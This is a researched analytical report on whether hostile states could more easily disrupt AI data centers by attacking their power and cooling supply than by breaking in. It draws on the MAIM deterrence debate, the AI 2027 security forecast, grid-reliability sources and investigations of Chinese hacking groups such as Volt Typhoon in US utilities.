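# Attacks on electricity and cooling supply as a route to disrupting AI data centers

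## What keeps an AI data center running, and why its supplies might be a target

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that holds the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI systems. The biggest campuses can draw as much electricity as a large city, and nearly all of it becomes heat that cooling equipment must carry outdoors. Operators keep the computers in protected halls, but much of the equipment that powers and cools them stands outside those halls, and some of it belongs to other companies many miles away. A hostile state might therefore find it easier to stop an AI cluster (thousands of AI chips networked to work as one machine) by cutting its power or cooling than by breaking into it.

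A break-in here means infiltration of the cluster's own computers, networks or staff. Physical attacks have already happened. Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, as Jabbour recounts in *When data centres become targets*. But a data center has layers of backup that an ordinary factory lacks, and the comparison depends largely on how well those layers work.

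### From the power plant to the chip

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from power plants over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and most businesses. Very large data centers often connect directly to the transmission lines. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) notes that large customers in many cases need such a connection. The line ends at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables run from there into the buildings. Some campuses also have their own power plants, but even these almost always connect to the grid at some point, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits.

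If the grid fails, a bank of batteries called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load for seconds or minutes while generators, usually diesel, start up and take over. *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (Langer, 2026) describes the standard that Equinix, a large operator of conventional data centers, sets for itself: two UPS systems on separate distribution paths, backup generators, and regular tests of the whole arrangement.

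At a site built that way, a grid blackout should not cut power to the chips. In *Annual outage analysis 2026*, a survey-based study for the Uptime Institute, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) do not expect grid failure to be a primary cause of data center outages for this reason. However, they note that the switch to generators sometimes fails and that trouble on the grid can disrupt diesel deliveries. Power is still the leading cause of serious outages in their data, mostly because of faults in the equipment that protects a site from grid failures: UPS systems, transfer switches and generators.

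Diesel generators suit short emergencies better than long ones. US clean-air law places heavy permitting requirements on sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that generators on the scale of a gigawatt (a billion watts) could reach that threshold within a few hours. A government could presumably relax the rule after an attack, but fuel would still be a constraint.

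A data center that disconnects from the grid may still be running. Large customers may switch to standby power automatically after a distant fault, even when their own supply never fails, according to *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid. Henry's *Large Load Risk* describes such a switch on July 22, 2026, when data centers in Northern Virginia moved roughly 3,000 megawatts (MW) to backup.

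### From the chip to the outside air

In a modern AI hall, liquid coolant absorbs heat from the chips as it runs through metal plates on them. The coolant then leaves the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, and passes the heat to a loop of water that carries it out of the computer rooms. Epoch AI explains that designs differ from there. Some sites use a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, to move the heat into an outer loop of water that partly evaporates in a cooling tower. Others use chillers that blow outside air across their coils, which saves most of the water.

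Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes the company's Fairwater AI data centers, reports that the first fill of the closed cooling loop takes as much water as about 20 homes use in a year. Microsoft expects that water to last six years or more. Such a site depends little on its daily water supply, but its pumps and chillers need continuous electricity. Backup power that covers the chips but not the chillers therefore keeps the site running only briefly.

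Ride-through is the time a facility keeps running after it loses power or cooling. Dense racks shorten it because more heat builds up in the same space. Equipment wear may shorten it further. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in AI chips' power demand are causing batteries, generators and cooling systems to malfunction or wear out far sooner than operators expected.

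Breakers, pumps and chillers also have computers, which the industry calls operational technology, that are separate from the AI cluster. Hacking the cooling controls is therefore an attack on the supply, while hacking the training servers is a break-in. NERC recommends that owners of large sites keep the two kinds of network firmly apart.

### How an AI campus differs from an ordinary cloud site

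AI data centers differ most visibly from others in how much power each rack uses. According to Epoch AI, a rack in a data center without AI commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, while a rack of current AI chips uses more than 100. Microsoft puts its Fairwater racks at about 140 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioners can cool a 10-kilowatt rack but not these AI racks, so AI data centers need large outdoor cooling plants that are easy to see in satellite images. Keeping a site's location secret therefore offers little protection.

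The campuses are also enormous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the following estimates for November:

| Campus | Power capacity for computing equipment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | about 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | about 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | about 824 MW |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. If cooling and other overheads add 20%, as Epoch AI assumes for companies such as Amazon, the first campus would need around 1,240 MW. These are estimates of capacity rather than actual use, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest campus now under way should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

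Construction costs have climbed too. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* cites the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's range of $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, without chips. The *Midyear Outlook* from CBRE, a rival firm, gives an average of $14 million to $16 million. Epoch AI's model allows $12 million per megawatt of computing power for land, buildings and utility works, and another $26 million for servers and networks. At that rate the largest campus would cost about $39 billion, with more than two-thirds of that spent on computers that can't run without power. In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank, put electricity at only about 5 percent of the yearly cost of the hardware, which is why operators want to run the hardware around the clock.

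AI sites vary most in their backup power. A cloud company typically spreads a service across several locations, and its customers notice at once if the service stops. A training run can stop and resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, so its owner has some reason to spend less on generators. Donnellan and colleagues report that some large training sites were built quickly, with designs similar to those of cryptocurrency mines and relatively low resilience, though they also see a more recent trend toward sturdier designs. Epoch AI finds that backup capacity at the largest AI sites is increasingly well below peak demand, and the Uptime Institute (2026) reports that some designers are considering less resilience in order to build faster and at lower cost.

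Microsoft says it chose a location with very dependable grid power for one recent site and did without UPS systems and on-site generation for the AI chips. It says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability, or less than an hour of downtime a year. This may well make economic sense, but a record of ordinary faults is a poor guide to what a deliberate attacker could do, because an attacker can choose when to strike.

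Each of Microsoft's Fairwater sites runs as one cluster, so a site-wide failure stops the whole cluster. Microsoft has also linked its sites with a dedicated fiber network, which lets it assign work across them. But NERC warns that when several data centers share one computing job, an interruption at one can cut activity at all of them, including those whose power supply is unaffected. NERC adds that this effect is not yet well documented.

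### Who owns and guards each stage

No single company controls the whole chain. In the United States, investor-owned utilities account for more than half of net generation and almost 80 percent of transmission, according to *Utility Security* (Shumard and Schneider, 2025). Public utilities, cooperatives and federal agencies hold nearly all the remaining transmission, and independent producers generate about a quarter of the power. The data center's owner usually takes over at or near the substation and is responsible for the UPS, generators and cooling plant. The AI developer may own none of this, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent much of their computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon.

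Security duties follow the same boundaries. NERC's *Physical Security* (2025), a draft of the American standard for substations, requires transmission owners to identify and protect sites whose loss in a physical attack could destabilize the wider grid. It may therefore not cover a substation that matters a great deal to one AI campus but whose loss wouldn't destabilize the grid.

NERC's voluntary 2026 guideline is meant to close that gap. It recommends that utilities and data center owners assess the connecting substation together, share surveillance and write joint plans for incidents. Binding rules may follow. The Uptime Institute (2026) reports that draft NERC standards would give data center operators their own duties toward the grid, and earlier NERC communications suggested a threshold of 20 MW, which would cover an estimated 95 percent of grid-powered data centers. The federal energy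 regulator has also cited NERC's concerns as evidence that the existing framework may not suit such customers, according to the National Law Review. Most of this work aims to protect the grid from sudden changes in data center demand, and a smaller part aims to protect data centers from a hostile state. Britain went further in one respect when it designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024.

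Private companies guard the computers as well, and not necessarily to a high standard. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that AI developers and data center operators were ill-equipped to protect models from top state-backed hackers, because a firm that spent enough on security would fall behind its competitors. The argument concerns theft rather than sabotage, but it is a reason not to assume that the computers are well protected and only the power supply is vulnerable.

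### What an attacker might want

A short interruption, of minutes or hours, would idle expensive chips and lose some unsaved work. Any disturbance that the backup fails to absorb can cause one, even without lasting damage, and the cluster can resume once supply returns. A single interruption would hardly change the course of a rival's AI program, though repeated ones might.

Causing an outage of weeks or months is much harder, because the attacker has to disable equipment that the owner cannot quickly replace. Shortages slow replacement further. CRE Daily reports delivery times of 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 68 to 113 weeks for one common type of transformer. These figures are for new orders during a building boom, so an owner could recover sooner if it had spares or if the government gave its order priority. NERC urges utilities and their large customers to plan together for rapid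 replacement.

Some states may prefer to maintain the threat of an attack without ever carrying one out. They could do this by pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a network in order to disrupt it later. Western governments say that a Chinese state-backed group they call Volt Typhoon has done this in US infrastructure. But the access can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it or at least suspects it, and the rival can then search for it.

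### What "easier" could mean

Power and cooling equipment appeals to attackers because it is visible and spread among many owners, which makes it easier to reach. But access matters little unless it lets an attacker disrupt the data center. An intruder in a utility's network has reached the grid but not the chips, and a site with good backup power may keep running. If the backup fails, a power cut can stop every chip on a campus at once, but it cannot steal a model or quietly corrupt one, as a break-in might.

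Attacks that leave physical damage cause longer disruptions, but they tend to be hard for the attacker to deny. A brief outage could pass for an accident, at least at first, because power lines fail every day for innocent reasons, while a drone strike could not.

The risk of retaliation may be the greatest drawback of attacking a data center's supplies. Transmission lines and power plants serve other customers too, and HSToday's *Interdependency* lists lost access to critical services among the consequences of an attack on a utility. A state trying to slow down an AI company could also cut off power to a hospital, and it should expect a response that reflects that harm. States also differ in how much they could lose in such an exchange. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has just 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, although retaliation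 need not target data centers.

The evidence for these comparisons is indirect, because no public record describes a state trying both routes against the same AI cluster. Strategic papers explain why a state might choose one route over the other, but they report no trials. Investigations of hacking at utilities document the attackers' access, and past attacks on grids show how long outages lasted, though mostly for customers other than data centers. Wartime strikes and accidents show what happens when a data center loses power or cooling. Plans for on-site power indicate how much backup future campuses will have, and calculations can convert hours of outage into days of lost training.

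## Strategic papers and scenarios that foresee attacks on power and cooling

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI development. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI must assume that its rivals will disable the project first. Those rivals might attack power plants and cooling systems, among other targets. The paper can explain a government's motives, but its claims about the effect of an attack are matters of judgment.

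### Why a state would sabotage a rival's AI

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics and restate the argument, which concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental work. They argue that the only state with superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. They expect the lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. The United States and China may be only months apart today, but that gap could become enormous if one side's research suddenly ran many times faster.

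Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that a powerful state would rather sabotage a leading rival's recursion than wait to see how it turned out. If the rival kept control of its AI, it could dominate other states, and they couldn't rely on its promises not to. If it lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies.

The sabotage also has to be possible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centers, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These claims are plausible, but little in them concerns electricity. Lax security, for example, makes a break-in easier but doesn't affect whether a site's generators would start.

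The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack. But under MAIM, the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should make the arrangement stable. He then puts rough probabilities on the prediction, with China as the saboteur:

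- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- Given that, China sabotages American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplied together, these estimates give about 25 percent. They come from one analyst and cover every kind of sabotage, from hacking to nuclear weapons. The six-month threshold would be hard to meet for an attacker relying on power cuts, who would have to keep several companies' main campuses without power for months or hit them repeatedly.

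### Where power and cooling stand on the escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder. Spying comes first, then covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade a training run. The next step is overt cyberattacks, which would target nearby power plants or the systems that cool the chips. Physical strikes on data centers follow, and then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

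In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis explains that the escalation ladder starts with small steps to give the victim a chance to back down and to let the attacker find out whether anything stronger is necessary. The paper is a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence.

The original paper therefore treats an attack on power or cooling as more serious than corrupting a training run and less serious than bombing the building. But it mentions the idea only briefly and doesn't estimate how long a cluster would stay offline. The attack it describes at this step is hacking, which in practice means attacking operational technology rather than physically damaging substations.

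Delaney's own escalation ladder places attacks on electricity at several levels. Deniable damage to grid connections is near the bottom, just above cyberattacks, and missile strikes on grid infrastructure are much higher. A nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the continent, is at the top. He expects each step to be much less likely than the one below it. His ladder seems more realistic because a hacker, a saboteur and a missile could all black out the same campus, but the victim's government would respond to each very differently.

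Deniability can both help and hinder a state that wants to deter its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can trace the saboteur. But they also want early attacks to show the rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival won't learn this if the operator blames the outage on a faulty breaker.

In *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, a 2025 paper for Carnegie Mellon University, Krejsa calls the American grid "the strategic chokepoint" in the AI race because computing power depends so directly on electricity. He expects Beijing to take more interest in the grid as it recognizes this dependence, and to accept more risk in its cyber operations. Citing a 2019 government audit, he adds that federal cybersecurity oversight covers only 10 to 20 percent of the US electricity system.

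American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $2 billion of extra spending on cyber and physical defenses by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion on computing. It also recommends federal security baselines for data centers and one authority to coordinate their water, power and data. The spending on defenses would be less than half a percent of the spending on computing, so the think tank evidently considers better protection cheap compared with what it protects.

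Both papers give good reasons to expect that attackers will be interested in the power and cooling supply, but those reasons don't show whether an attack would shut down a particular campus. An inspection of a real site, such as the one the consultancy Gladstone AI has described, is better evidence of that.

### AI 2027 and its security forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain spreads its computing over campuses across the country and links them with fiber so that they work almost as one. By late 2025 the campuses draw 2 gigawatts. China, which has only about 12 percent of the world's AI computing, instead concentrates its computing in one place. In mid-2026 it creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant new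 data center and secure housing for researchers. According to a summary by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, the zone holds millions of chips, or about 10 percent of the world's AI computing.

*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025) sets out the assumptions behind the sabotage in the story. Both sides poison some of each other's training data in 2026, and the cyberattacks become more aggressive after China steals an American model in early 2027. The attackers try to stay hidden at first, because an undetected bug can disrupt a project for weeks or months, but later they care less about detection. Dean models only cyberattacks on the AI projects themselves, not attacks on their power or cooling.

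He measures success by the effect on the other side's research multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes because AI systems help with it. Dean expects the following slowdowns:

| Date | Slowdown of China's project | Slowdown of the American project |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2% | 1% |
| April 2027 | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 5% |

Even the largest of these is far from a halt. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 10 in August to 200 in December 2027, while the Chinese project is under the heaviest attack in the forecast. By the arithmetic in one of Dean's footnotes, it would have reached about 333 without the sabotage.

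There is little evidence for these percentages. Dean relies partly on a January 2025 poll of ten people at a security forecasting session. Their combined estimate was that American AI would have to be about 23 times better at hacking for the United States to gain an extra month's lead within three months. Dean treats a month gained in three as a slowdown of roughly a third. The forecast helps identify which assumptions matter, but it can't show that a real campaign would have this effect.

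Having one large site helps China in this forecast. Dean expects China to cut off the zone's outside network connections, separate its research teams, and reach the highest level of security a few months before the United States, whose data centers are more spread out. But a single site is probably a disadvantage for power supply, because one failure at a site that holds most of a country's AI computing could stop most of its AI work. A nuclear plant next door shortens the path electricity has to travel, but attacking a working reactor would be far more serious than hacking a training run.

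Dean expects both projects to be able to resist theft by the world's most capable states by the end of 2027. His security levels measure how hard it is to steal models and research secrets, so a company could reach the top level without backup generators. If he is right, break-ins will become much harder just as rivals have the strongest reason to act, and attackers may turn to power and cooling instead.

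### Would a rival know when to act?

MAIM requires a state to notice that its rival is close to a decisive advantage, and several critics doubt that it could. Within weeks of the proposal's publication, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded for the research institute RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later summarized their view that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for an attack. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so there may never be a decisive moment.

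MIRI adds that a developer can approach any red line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Drawing the line at fully automated AI research leaves it very late, because such research might lead to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Inspections could give earlier warning, but the proposal expects states to secure them by threatening sabotage, and a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't detect.

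Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case about visibility in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line, noting that governments have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals still seem unwilling to find out. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

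The reply is more convincing on red lines than on timing. A vague threat can make a rival cautious, but the state making it still has to decide when to carry it out. Attacking the power supply doesn't help with that decision, and satellite images can't show what the latest model can do. Hackers inside the company's network might find out, so a state would probably want to break in for intelligence even if it planned to cut the power.

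### How much a delay is worth

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. It would be hard to get malicious software that destroys hardware onto every machine, especially when different organizations own them. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept making progress, and he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample. The organizers of a game also decide how much damage each attack does.

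MIRI lists turning off the power as a simple way for a defender to stop malicious software from spreading to more hardware. A power cut normally leaves most of the hardware intact, which might lead a defender to choose it but also means that a simple outage gains an attacker little time.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that an owner can rebuild a destroyed data center or move the training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection to deterrence from Rehman and colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

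Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research. It might also avoid the riskiest methods if those were the ones most likely to provoke an attack. And if it pressed on, other states would know how determined it was.

Whether a temporary outage is enough depends on what the attacker wants. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A rival that far behind could catch up by delaying the leader for six months while continuing its own work, so a temporary outage might be enough. Russia, which Delaney considers unable to compete in AI by other means, would only gain time, and would have to keep attacking for as long as it wanted the other side to stay behind. Anyone hoping to prevent superintelligence altogether would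 have the same problem. The number of days of training lost in an outage is a separate calculation, which depends on checkpoints and repair times.

### Spreading out and hardening the computers

The target state could make sabotage less effective by spreading its computing over more sites or protecting it better. The RAND critics think there are already too many sites for the plan to work. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a campaign against all of a country's AI, but a weaker one if the aim is to interrupt the few projects closest to superintelligence, which may depend on a handful of very large campuses.

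Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed training to make individual sites less important, and suggest a determined government could put data centers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money that a company in a race can't spare.

Rock and concrete can shield an underground data center's computers from a missile, but electricity still has to come in and heat still has to get out. Unless the site had its own protected power plant, some of its most important equipment would remain on the surface. Hardening only the computer halls could therefore make the power and cooling supply a more attractive target.

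Dispersal helps more, though it is expensive. If each campus has its own connection to the grid, an attacker must cause several outages to stop all of them. But work can move to another site only if that site has spare capacity, and the American Security Project notes that demand for AI computing currently exceeds supply. NERC warns that campuses sharing one training job may also stop together. Krejsa sees another drawback, which is that attackers will have more targets as companies build more data centers close to their users.

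RAND researchers have since developed resilience into a separate strategy. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure and add redundancy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry, so that the United States can avoid disaster however AI develops.

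This is close to the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other, and they warn against hardening that could look like a drastic escalation. They don't specify which protections for power supplies would look that way. A second grid connection or backup generators protect a campus from storms as well as saboteurs, so a rival would have trouble treating them as preparation for war. Backup power may be one of the few kinds of protection that both camps could accept.

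### The risk of war

The RAND critics worry most about escalation. Because neither side could be sure when the other was becoming dangerous, each would watch the other with growing suspicion and might attack by mistake. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". MIRI also worries that if sabotage only delays a project, a state determined to stop it will be tempted to threaten things outside the AI industry, which is much more dangerous.

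Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race itself. They argue that a state that feared domination might go to war anyway, and that escalating in smaller steps, with regular talks about what each side would not tolerate, gives both sides a chance to stop before war. They also expect opinion to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they think governments may come to regard a bid for superintelligence as an act of war.

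Attacks on electricity are a difficult case for this reply. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves cite the fact that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid as an example of deterrence working without precise red lines. If they are right, the same threat of retaliation should discourage the attacks on data centers' power that *Superintelligence Strategy* places halfway up its escalation ladder, at least those that would also black out a city.

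A narrower attack might carry less risk. Delaney suggests that governments that favor MAIM should build data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. A power plant that serves only one campus would fit that idea better than a shared transmission line. But the company and its government might still see an attack on such a plant as an act of war, and the legal and practical consequences would depend on much more than how many people lost power.

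Delaney also points out that states routinely hack each other, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers show that a state will hit commercial data centers in wartime. They are much weaker evidence of what China or the United States, both nuclear powers, would do to the other in peacetime.

### The same argument applied to China

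In most of these papers and scenarios, China attacks American data centers because the United States is ahead. Delaney says the same logic applies to any pair of rivals, and he names China as the saboteur only for simplicity. In Dean's forecast, the United States does most of the damage because its AI systems are much better at hacking. An American government that feared a Chinese breakthrough would have the same motive to cut power to a Chinese data center campus, and the same worries about timing, repair and retaliation.

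The United States and China might recover at different speeds. China has less AI computing, so losing one large site could set it back further. However, Krejsa reports that China can add electricity more quickly and cheaply than the United States. China also makes most of the world's batteries and controls much of the supply of power electronics, so an American data center might need Chinese replacement parts after a serious attack by China.

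## Chinese access to American utilities: what investigators have reported

According to the strategic papers, states are likely to prepare attacks on a rival's power supply well before carrying them out. The best public evidence of such preparation concerns Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-backed hacking group. Investigators have found the group in the networks of energy companies, water utilities and many other American organizations. They haven't reported that it caused a blackout, and they attribute its choice of targets mainly to a possible war over Taiwan.

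### The first warnings

Microsoft and the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) publicly disclosed the group's existence on May 24, 2023. They apparently coordinated their announcements, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Profile VoltFlax Typhoon* (2024) by EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, date the first intrusions to mid-2021, both on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases.

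Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Utilities were one of nine affected sectors, which also included manufacturing, shipping and education. The original warning was therefore mainly about communications and less about electricity.

Electricity became more prominent in a second advisory, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and allied agencies on February 7, 2024. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* reports that the agencies had found most of the compromises in four sectors: communications, energy, transportation, and water. Some of the victims were small organizations. The agencies also found signs that the hackers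 had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

The agencies had high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself in office networks so that it could later move into operational technology and disrupt it. Their judgment was broader and more confident than Microsoft's. But the security company DeepStrike points out that it concerns the hackers' probable intent and doesn't prove that they disrupted anything.

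In December 2023, between the two warnings, the FBI used a court order to disrupt the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that hid where the hackers' traffic came from. The Justice Department announced the operation at the end of January. Uren (2026) notes in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the botnet had been active since at least February 2022. Disrupting it took away one way for the hackers to hide, but didn't remove them from every network they had already entered.

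Some analysts doubt that Volt Typhoon ran the botnet. SecuriTricks' *Will the Real Volt Typhoon Please Stand Up?* (2025) summarizes an analysis that contrasts the group's sophisticated targeting with the botnet's simple evasion tactics. After the FBI's action, the botnet's operators changed little except their hosting companies. A separate contractor may have run it for several customers. If so, any intrusion that investigators traced only through the botnet would be harder to attribute, though this wouldn't account for what they found inside victims' networks.

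### A small utility in Massachusetts

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a town-owned utility northwest of Boston, is the best-known electricity company among the victims. CybelAngel's *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure* reports that the utility learned of the intrusion when the FBI called its assistant general manager. By then, the hackers had been in its network for most of a year, according to TechRadar's *Volt Typhoon threat group had access to American utility networks*.

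The security company Dragos, which specializes in industrial equipment and helped the utility respond, reported that the hackers were in the network for more than 300 days, looking for operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid. This material has little commercial value, but it would help someone who wanted to interfere with the electricity supply. It could also help an intelligence service that only wanted to understand American infrastructure, so the theft doesn't prove what the hackers intended.

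It is unclear why the group chose Littleton. It may have been an easy target, or a place to learn about equipment that larger utilities also use. The break-in shows that the group could stay in a small utility for a long time without the staff noticing, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do the same at the high-voltage transmission companies that supply the biggest AI campuses.

Dragos has since reported that Volt Typhoon is still active, and that another group, which it calls Sylvanite, gains the first access to utilities and passes it on to Volt Typhoon. The Record reports that Sylvanite's targets include power generation and transmission companies in North America, Europe, Guam and Saudi Arabia, among other places. Dragos stresses that Sylvanite "is not the team that's going in and causing an effect," but receiving access this way would let Volt Typhoon spend its time on the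 harder work that follows.

Nobody has published a reliable total of Volt Typhoon's victims. When pressed by reporters, US officials said any number they gave would probably be too low.

### China's denials and the Geneva meeting

China denies sponsoring Volt Typhoon. In August 2024 its embassy in Washington said the group was a ransomware gang called Dark Power with no state backing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. Chinese officials have also accused US agencies of inventing the campaign to win larger budgets.

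The ransomware explanation fits the public evidence poorly. Ransomware gangs make money by locking or stealing data and demanding payment. Investigators instead describe hackers who stayed quiet for months and took passwords, network plans and operating documents. The accusation about budgets is harder to test, because US agencies have withheld much of the underlying evidence and security companies profit from alarm about state hackers. But anyone making it would have to explain why several governments and private companies, with different sources of data, reached similar conclusions.

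The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had come close to admitting responsibility for intrusions into American infrastructure. According to its sources, they linked the intrusions to growing US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. The account relies on anonymous American officials, and China hasn't publicly confirmed it.

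If the report is accurate, the meeting is a rare sign of how Beijing might use such access for deterrence. With a private hint, Beijing could let Washington know about the access without admitting to it publicly. The officials' reported condition concerned Taiwan, and nothing in the report suggests that they asked the United States to slow its AI development.

### The August 2026 operation concerned a different group

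On August 26, 2026, the US government announced that it had seized internet domains used by a Chinese hacking operation called QTFY, disabling two of the operation's main tools. QTFY's targets included the Department of Energy, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that court records also list power companies, hospitals and banks.

The government attributes QTFY to a private contractor, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, rather than to Volt Typhoon. China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army were the main users of its tools, according to the Justice Department affidavit described in The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. Uren counts the operation as the third separate US disruption of a Chinese botnet since December 2023, after the KV botnet and Raptor Train. The Justice Department tied Raptor Train to a group called Flax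 Typhoon.

"Target" also covers a wide range of results. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the two agencies issued with the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, includes a dated sample of the group's activity. The entries on energy are these:

| Date | Target | What the agencies report |
|---|---|---|
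| May 2018 | US Department of Energy | The hackers scanned the network and failed to get in |
| 2021 | Energy sector systems in Taiwan | The hackers installed remote-access software |
| May 2024 | US power and telecommunications companies | The hackers scanned for weaknesses |
| September 2024 | Three Energy Department laboratories | The hackers used previously unknown software flaws |
| March 2025 | A US power company | The hackers scanned the network and failed to get in |

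The May 2024 campaign also stole data from more than 300 organizations worldwide. The agencies name defense contractors, financial institutions and universities among the victims, but not power companies, so their list doesn't establish that QTFY entered an American electric utility. The clearest success against energy companies was in Taiwan.

News reports have not always distinguished attempted breaches from successful ones. The Record reported that the tools helped hackers breach several federal agencies. The Hacker News (2026) updated its story on September 2 to reflect a Justice Department correction, and the story now quotes the department as calling the agencies "targets".

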